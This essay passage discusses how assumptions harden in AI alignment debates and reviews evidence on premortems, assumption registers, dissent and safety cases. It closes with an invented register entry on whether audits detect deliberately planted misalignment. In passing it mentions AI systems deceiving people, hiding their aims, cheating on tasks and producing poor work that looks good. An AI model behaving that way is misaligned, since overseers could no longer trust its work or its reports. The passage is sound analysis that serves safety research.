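People who warn about AI also work from assumptions, and some founded their organizations because they thought alignment would be very hard. If Koehler is right that reasoning from a premise makes people more confident in it, a researcher who spends years working out how a misaligned system might deceive people could become more certain that such systems are coming, even if she has learned little about how likely they are.

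Contrary evidence is also easy to explain away. A critic can treat a model's bad behavior as evidence that alignment is failing, and its good behavior as evidence that the real difficulty has not begun or that the model is hiding its aims. Either explanation of good behavior might be correct, and Anthropic said in 2023 that a very bad scenario could look like a good one for a long time. But a critic who explains away every good result this way shows the third sign of hardening just as clearly as an optimist who blames every failure on the test.

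Several of the critics respond to evidence. Hubinger lowered one of his estimates. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt expected the main problem to be increasingly sophisticated cheating, but he now thinks AI is more likely to produce poor work that looks good. He also made testable predictions, giving a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he complained about would become much rarer within a year and a 45 per cent chance that it would almost disappear. He expects similar misalignment to persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to check.

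Someone who doubts a pessimistic assumption may still be wise to act on it. Too much caution would delay useful technology and cost a great deal of money if alignment turns out to be easy, but too little could be catastrophic if it turns out to be hard. That difference is a reason to plan for the hard case, but not evidence that alignment is hard. Greenblatt's predictions for the easier tasks come due in April 2027, and they will test his view of current systems much better than his view of systems more capable than people.

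## Tests of methods for keeping assumptions open to question

Optimists and pessimists about alignment could both keep their assumptions open to question by writing them down, arguing against them, or paying someone else to challenge them. Planners, engineers and intelligence analysts have recommended such methods for decades. Researchers have tested only some of them, and usually measured what people wrote or felt at the end of a session rather than whether anyone caught a false assumption in time.

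### Writing assumptions down

The research organization RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. James Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a check on a plan that already exists. It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those nobody has stated.
2. Pick out the ones that are "load-bearing", so that the plan fails without them, and also vulnerable to events.
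3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help the assumption hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

For the factory roof, a signpost could be a sag of more than 10 millimetres under the platform. Strengthening the beams would be a shaping action, and buying cooling units that also work at ground level would be a hedging action. But RAND designed the method for assumptions about the future, which nobody can check yet. A survey can check the roof's strength now, so it would be better than any signpost.

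Dewar described hardening without using the word. He warned that the assumptions behind a successful plan can disappear into an organization's routines and become "unchallengeable" because everyone accepts them, so he recommended revisiting them even when the plan is working. He also suggested showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, which tempts them to add one.

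His evidence consists of cases. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning seemed taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn. The method had revealed the assumption, but too late to change much, because the market fell before the company had properly considered the possibility.

Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count. In an earlier report of the same name, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) wrote that nothing done in the short term could "prove" that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not help without a rival plan for comparison. They proposed judging the method by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test because planners may also like a method that only reassures them.

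Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adapted the idea to safety in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), which ties each warning sign to an assumption that a system's safety depends on. The entry for each sign must state the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what people will do if it fails. For example, NASA set up an independent technical authority after the Columbia shuttle accident, on the assumption that engineers would wait for its approval. Leveson suggested tracking how long approvals took, because engineers might begin to work around a slow reviewer.

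Leveson also has staff ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail, because many accidents began with a hazard that somebody had ruled out as too unlikely. This makes it harder to dismiss a danger with an invented probability, but it produces long lists. Her team's analysis of the new NASA authority found 250 potential risks. She thought this manageable, since most needed no continual checking and, before Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme had been collecting 600 measurements a month.

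Leveson reports that a trial of a related method at a drinking water plant produced 43 warning signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff thought 14 of the signs important enough to add to their safety system. The trial shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced operators had not been watching, but it does not show that any of the new signs later warned of a real failure. Leveson says her own experience with documenting assumptions "is clearly not scientific proof".

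People can also disable a warning sign once it becomes inconvenient. When staff at the Bhopal chemical plant switched off the refrigeration, they raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer warn them early. Leveson suggests having people outside the project do the monitoring, since they have less reason to change the threshold.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from past disasters to AI and object to "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which they say include some audits and documentation. An assumption register could become such a ritual if staff fill it in because a release checklist requires it and nobody opens it again. It would then record doubts without affecting any decision, as NASA's list of critical items did for the backup O-ring.

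### Asking people to argue against themselves

Telling people to be fair does not seem to help much. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. Readers who were told to be objective still preferred the study that agreed with them and came away more convinced. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and that instruction removed the bias.

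The roof team could ask this question about the cracks in the ceiling. If its engineers would have taken a smooth ceiling as a sign that the roof was strong, they have to count cracks as at least some sign that it is weak. Asking the question takes almost no effort, but somebody has to remember to do it two years into a project, whereas Lord and his colleagues gave participants the question just before they needed it.

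Intelligence services use a longer exercise called a key assumptions check. Analysts write down their main conclusion and every premise it needs, then ask why each premise must be true and what information would undermine it. A CIA handbook from 2009 illustrates this with the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, when many people assumed that the killer drove a white van, but he and his accomplice were using a blue car. The exercise suits the Iraq estimate well, because analysts would have had to list the tanker truck as a premise. It is probably the clearest case of a method that is widely recommended but barely tested. RAND researchers reported in 2016 that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to evaluate whether their structured techniques work.

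Experimenters have studied premortems more. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) asks a team to assume that its project has failed and explain why. Each member writes down reasons alone. They then take turns reading one aloud, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded every reason. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Having members write alone should help bring out facts that only one of them knows. The lead engineer might write "nobody surveyed the roof" even if she would not have interrupted a meeting to say it.

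In an article recommending the premortem, a method for catching mistaken assumptions, Klein cites 1989 research as finding that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30 per cent. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked this against the original experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People had produced about 30 per cent more reasons, but nobody had assessed whether the reasons were any good. Klein had reported an increase in quantity as an increase in accuracy.

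Later experiments tested premortems more directly. Collins describes one in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined that it had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined a success or did an unrelated task. The reported effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but the sample was small. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ clearly.

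The experiments on explanation make this result less surprising. Explaining why a plan might have failed can make failure seem more likely, just as explaining why an assumption might be true can strengthen belief in it. A premortem may therefore lower confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one. If it lowers everyone's confidence in every assumption by 15 points, the team becomes more cautious but no better at telling which assumption needs a survey.

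An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to measuring that. Collins reports that they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that the real project had missed. There were only about 20 teams, each with four to six people, but this is the most relevant evidence for engineers.

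It is less certain whether people then act on the risks. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. The teams listed 17.8 reasons for failure on average and often mentioned that their game was too complex, but few scaled it back. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

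Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Staff there credited the technique with greatly improving their ability to identify risks. They know their projects better than any student does, but they were assessing a method they had chosen.

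General training about bias might help in situations where nobody has scheduled an exercise. PsyPost describes a field experiment in which students worked on a case, modelled on the Challenger launch, about whether a racing team should enter a race. Students who had already been trained came up with fewer arguments for racing, the worse choice, and were more likely to choose the better option. Unlike most premortem studies, this one measured whether people made the right decision. However, it is a single experiment and needs repeating.

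### Assigned and genuine dissent

In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the available experiments on appointed devil's advocates and found that people made better decisions after hearing one than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. An expert's recommendation alone is a weak standard of comparison, but many design reviews offer nothing more.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely held a minority view than when a member played devil's advocate. In related work, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side. An engineer who knows that a colleague has to object can listen without reconsidering the assumption.

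Managers cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, but they can invite people who already disagree. This is consistent with the group experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which groups did better when their members started out with different preferences. For a review of alignment audits, managers would invite a researcher who has criticized the audits in public rather than tell a member of the audit team to raise objections. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", their word for relentlessly critical thinkers. Their advice fits Nemeth's results, though no experiment has shown what happens to a company that employs such people for years. Colleagues may learn to discount someone who objects to everything, and managers can overrule even sincere dissenters with good reasons, as Thiokol's managers did.

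### Helping people to recognize a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley also looked for ways to stop people from mistaking a lucky escape for a success. In a 2016 article with Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers, they combined a laboratory experiment with NASA's anomaly records. They identified the same two factors as Madsen's work on unmanned missions: an emphasis on safety and the importance of the project. A manager can influence both, for example by starting a review with what the crew would lose if the analysis were wrong.

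After staff recognize a near miss, someone still has to find its cause. Stressing a project's importance may also have less effect at a company that already calls every project vital, because staff may stop noticing. The experiments on "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses suggest a more specific change, which is to ask on the incident form what would have happened if the lucky part had gone differently. For the cooling unit that slid towards the skylight, the answer would mention the people in the canteen. In experiments using short stories, researchers have shown that such wording changes decisions, but the question might lose its effect if staff had to answer it every week.

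### Safety cases

To build a safety case, a developer breaks a claim such as "this model is safe to use for writing code" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. A reader can then see that the main claim depends on audits, for example, and ask what happens if the audits fail. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them for training the most capable AI models.

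A case written before training would concern a model that does not exist yet, so its authors would have to assume that the new model will resemble earlier ones in certain respects, or that monitoring will detect it if it does not. Writing those assumptions down before the money is spent would be a real gain, but at that point the authors know least and the company most wants approval.

Leveson has long objected that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case is the standard example. Reporting only selected tests can make weak evidence look strong, even if every reported result is genuine. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and its developers include only three passes in the safety case. A reader who thinks they ran only three tests would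 calculate that an unsafe model had a 12.5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.5³). Its chance of passing at least three of the ten is about 95 per cent.

Developers should register their tests before running them and report every result, and a separate team should try to write the case that the system is dangerous. Both steps would make a safety case more like Lord's question about the opposite result. No controlled comparison appears to show that safety cases reduce accidents, and one would be hard to run because serious accidents are rare and regulators usually change several rules at once.

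### How often does anyone check independently?

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for evidence of outside checking in a pilot of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Alignment researchers therefore seem to qualify their own claims much more often than they get other people to test them.

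The sample was only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone, so nobody can tell whether another reader would have agreed. None of the ten cited an independent check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). The measure also misses replications that other researchers carry out after a paper appears, so a count that included them might be higher. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

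He also proposes that researchers keep a "living uncertainty register", a list of unknowns that they update as evidence comes in. In a separate trial of his scoring scheme on eight papers, hardly any of the papers had anything like it.

### A register entry for trust in audits

An AI company could combine several of these methods in a register of its most important assumptions. The entry below uses an imaginary company and invented figures.

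| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Our audits would detect serious misalignment |
| Reason | Auditors found the fault in 8 of 10 models that colleagues had secretly trained to misbehave |
| Scope | Models no more capable than the current one, on chat and coding tasks of up to eight hours; not cybersecurity tests |
| Owner | The head of a review group that does not report to the audit team |
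| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or the start of training for a more capable model, if that comes first |
| Dependent decisions | Public release; the model's access to internal code; how much of its work people monitor |
| Observation that would end it | A model that passed takes a severely harmful action of a kind the audit did not flag, or auditors miss the fault in 4 or more of the next 10 test models |

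The reason for the assumption is a test that the audits could have failed, but the test is not strong evidence. Finding eight of ten planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate of about 49 to 94 per cent, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. Anyone who copies the assumption into a safety case should include its reason and scope.

The company has to write down which observation would end the assumption before it sees the next result, which makes it harder to explain a failure away. The threshold of 4 misses in 10 is a compromise between dropping a sound assumption and keeping a false one. If the auditors still catch 80 per cent of faults, they will miss at least 4 in 10 about 12 per cent of the time, and the company will wrongly drop the assumption. If their detection rate has fallen to 50 per cent, the company will correctly drop it about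 83 per cent of the time. The other condition doesn't depend on statistics. Under an entry like this, Anthropic would have stopped trusting its audits after the incidents of 2026.

The expiry date means that whoever wants to keep relying on the audits must again justify doing so. "Assumption, survey to follow" had neither a date nor an owner, so the roof team could postpone the survey without anyone deciding to do without it. Here, the model should lose its access to internal code on 31 March unless the owner renews the entry based on new evidence. Without that consequence, renewal could become as routine as Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint.

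Nobody appears to have tested whether entries like this one keep people's confidence in line with their evidence. A company with 100 recorded assumptions could assign owners and expiry dates to a random half of them. A year later, it could count how many assumptions in each half people had checked and how many had turned out to be false.
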